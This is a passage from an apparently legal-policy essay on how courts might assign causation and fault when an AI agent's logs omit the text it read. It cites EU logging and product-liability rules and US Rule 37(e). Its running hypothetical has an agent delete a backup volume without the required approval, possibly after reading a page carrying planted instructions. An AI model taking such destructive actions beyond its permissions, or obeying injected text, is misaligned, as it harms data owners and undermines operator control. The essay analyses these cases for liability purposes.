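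The objection weakens the rule only as an argument against causation. Harm brought forward makes the excess share too low, which, as *Causality and Association* notes, favours the defendant. A ratio below 2 is therefore even weaker evidence against causation than it seems, but a properly measured ratio above 2 still shows that causation was probable.

### Where the range falls

A range for the probability of necessity can lie entirely above 0.5, entirely below it, or across it. The backup case can end up in any of these positions, depending on what the investigators know about the page:

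| What the investigators know | Probability that the page was necessary | Position |
|---|---|---|
| It contained an approval | 0.87 to 0.98 | Above |
| It called the volume out of date | 0.66 to 1 | Above |
| It resembled the rest of the runbook, where 1% of pages contain an approval | 0.19 to 0.27 | Below |
| It resembled pages of which one in eight contains an approval | 0.496 to 0.59 | Across |
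| Nothing about its text | 0 to 1 | Across |

If the whole range is above 0.5, the page was probably necessary, and the next questions are duty and breach. If the whole range is below 0.5, a claim that depends on the page should fail. The developer is not automatically at fault in that case, because the claimant still has to prove the developer's own duty and breach. A range can also fall below 0.5 when the page's text is known. For example, if an agent deletes a volume in 60% of runs with filler text and 90% of runs with the page, only 33% to 44% of the deletions after that page would not have happened without it.

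A range that crosses 0.5 does not mean that the chances are even, and taking the midpoint of 0 to 1 would be a guess about what the page contained. A court still has to decide the case, and it rules against whoever has the burden of proof. This can leave an injured person with nothing. Suppose the owner of the lost data sues the page's author, and the claim fails because the page may have been harmless. The owner then sues the developer, arguing that the agent acted without encouragement, and that claim fails because the page may have contained an approval. The range is the same in both lawsuits, and the owner loses both because the owner has the burden of proof each time.

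### Logging duties in the EU

The AI Act requires fewer records than an investigator would want. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring the system after its release. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the input data that led to a match. For other systems, it does not explicitly require logs to contain the text of each input. A developer could argue that a document number and a time are enough, and a regulator could reply that nobody can trace a risk to its source without the text.

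Article 19, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers (the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name) to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and the period must be longer if the system's purpose requires it.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. From the same starting dates, companies that supply models or tools for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information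 and technical access they will give its provider. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt. These agreements could help investigators obtain records that only a model company holds.

An agent that looks after a company's servers may fall outside these rules. One way an AI system can count as high-risk is by being a safety component, but under the amended act, AI used solely for purposes such as automation or service efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

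### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the rules on compensation for defective products and counts software as a product. Member states must bring their national rules into force by 9 December 2026. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their damage, but they don't have to prove a breach of duty.

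The company in the backup example could not use these rules, because they compensate only natural persons and exclude data used for professional purposes. Suppose instead that a home assistant deletes a family's photographs after reading a web page. The trace contains the page's address but not its text, and the page has since changed.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can have the court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose such evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. But Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which does not seem to include text that no software stored. Read literally, the presumption does not apply to a developer who never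 logged the text.

Other presumptions may still help the family. The court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused any damage of a kind typical of that defect. The court must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The directive's articles do not define "likely" numerically, so they give judges no rule for treating a range of 0.4 to 0.7. A breach of mandatory safety rules can also create a presumption of defect, but only if those rules are meant to protect against the damage in question. It is debatable whether the AI Act's logging duties would qualify.

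The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but to do so it might need to show that the web page contained an instruction from the family. It cannot show that without the page's text, so the gap in the trace would then hurt the developer and not the claimant. An instruction planted by a stranger would help the developer less, because liability for a defective product can be reduced by the injured person's fault but not by a third party's contribution.

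A company that keeps its logs only for the AI Act's minimum of six months could lawfully delete them long before a claim arrives. Under the directive, people have three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The outer limit is usually ten years after the product reached the market.

### Lost electronic evidence in US courts

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs what US federal courts may do when a party loses electronic evidence. EDRM's *Rule 37* gives the rule's text with the drafting committee's 2015 note. The December 2025 amendments to the civil rules, listed on the US Courts website, did not change the rule. It applies only if a party should have preserved the information for a lawsuit that was under way or reasonably foreseeable, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. If the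 loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm. The court may presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it.

The rule does not help with most unlogged inputs, because it creates no new duty to keep records and does not apply to information lost before anyone could foresee a lawsuit. In the backup case, there was not yet any dispute when the logging software failed to store the page. The rule would matter if the company overwrote its last copy of the page after the incident. A court could then order limited measures if the company had been careless, or adopt a presumption about the text if it had destroyed the copy deliberately. In the MJ Rathbun case, the operator wiped the agent's server after the attack had become public, so intent would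 have been the central question if anyone had sued.

Courts have long allowed an inference from the destruction of evidence, as Allman (2024) recounts. The committee's reason for requiring intent is statistical as well as moral. It argues that information lost through negligence may have favoured either side. Suppose that 10% of pages would incriminate the company that holds them. If the company carelessly loses 1% of all pages, 10% of the lost ones are still incriminating, so the loss is not evidence of what they said. If it destroys half of the incriminating pages and carelessly loses 1% of the others, about 85% of the missing pages are incriminating. The first gap is random and the second is selective, in the sense described earlier, and the rule in effect requires the court to decide which kind it is dealing with.

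### Who should bear the gap

The first reason to presume against the party that failed to log is that doing so gives it an incentive to keep logs. Suppose that full traces would show a company to be at fault in 60 of 100 incidents, and that claimants lose whenever the decisive text is missing. The company then loses 60 cases if it keeps full traces and none if it doesn't. If the company is instead presumed at fault and cannot rebut the presumption without the text, it loses all 100 cases without traces and only 60 with them, so keeping them becomes worthwhile. Storing a page also costs the company very little, while the injured person cannot store it.

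The argument also depends on access to evidence. Chambers' *Defective by Design* observes that manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people they injure, and that this has long obstructed claims. Disclosure helps only if a record exists and the injured person has a procedure for using it. Of the 63 public documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only one clearly showed how a user or an affected person could challenge what an agent had done.

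On the same figures, a blanket presumption would make the company pay in 40 of the 100 incidents even though it was not at fault. Some of those companies would have lost the text through a server failure, or never controlled it because a model provider ran the search. Courts would also often presume improbable facts. In the weighted backup example, they would presume an approval, although only 6% of the pages that came before a deletion contained one.

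Fear of a presumption also leads people to record too much. The federal committee wrote its rule partly because litigants were spending too much effort and money preserving information to avoid severe sanctions. For agents, excessive recording would also worsen the privacy problem described earlier.

What counts as "unfavourable" also depends on who the court decides failed to log. If the developer controlled the logging, the unfavourable text is a harmless page, because nothing in it would excuse the agent's decision. If the deployer switched the logging off, the unfavourable text is an approval in the deployer's own runbook. The same missing page would therefore move from one end of the range to the other without any new evidence about what it said.

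Instead of adopting a general presumption, courts should bar a party from relying on the end of the range that favours it if that party could easily have recorded the text before an irreversible action and had a duty or a clear reason to do so. A developer could not then defend itself by suggesting that the page might have contained an approval, unless it had other evidence of one, such as an edit history. The court would not have to pretend to know what the page said, and a party that lost the text despite reasonable care would keep its defence. Where Rule 37(e) applies, US courts can already do something similar by forbidding a party that carelessly lost information from presenting certain evidence. This rule gives parties a weaker incentive to keep records than a full presumption would, because a claimant who cannot otherwise prove the case still loses. Full presumptions make more sense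 for deliberate destruction and for companies that ignore a specific legal duty to record the text.

### A model statement of findings

Whatever rule a court applies, it needs a report that separates measurements from assumptions. The following statement is a proposed form, not an established one. It uses the invented figures from the backup case and assumes the runbook has no version history.

| Item | Statement |
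|---|---|
| Action | The agent deleted a backup volume. Its rules required approval, and the trace contains none. |
| What is missing | The trace lacks the text of one runbook page, about 740 tokens long, which the agent fetched shortly before the deletion. The logging software stored only the document number. |
| Measurements | The agent deleted the volume in 24 of 200 re-runs with neutral filler (12%, 95% confidence interval 8% to 17%). The rate was 35% with a page calling the volume out of date and 90% with an approval. |
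| Assumptions | No other input is missing, and the re-runs behave like the original agent. Comparisons with earlier recorded decisions support both assumptions but do not prove them. |
| Range | With no assumption about the page's text, the probability that it was necessary for the deletion is between 0 and 1. If it resembled the rest of the runbook, where 1% of pages contain an approval, the probability is between 19% and 27%. |
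| Tipping point | If the page never prevents a deletion, a page that doubled the rate to 24% (an odds ratio of about 2.3) would have a probability of necessity of 50%. In the weighted calculation, the result reaches 50% when 12.7% of comparable pages contain an approval, or 7.9% if the page may also prevent deletions. |
| Finding on cause | The evidence does not establish whether the page was probably necessary. The weighted result suggests that it was not, but depends on an unverified share of approvals. |
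| Finding on fault | The evidence does not support a finding against the page's author. The deletion tool did not check the approvals register, and that omission was necessary for the deletion unless the page contained a genuine approval. Whether the omission breached a duty is for the court to decide. |
| What would settle it | A dated copy of the page would settle what the agent read. An edit history that ruled out an approval would lower the weighted range to between 15% and 23%. A confirmed approval would raise the probability to between 87% and 98%. |
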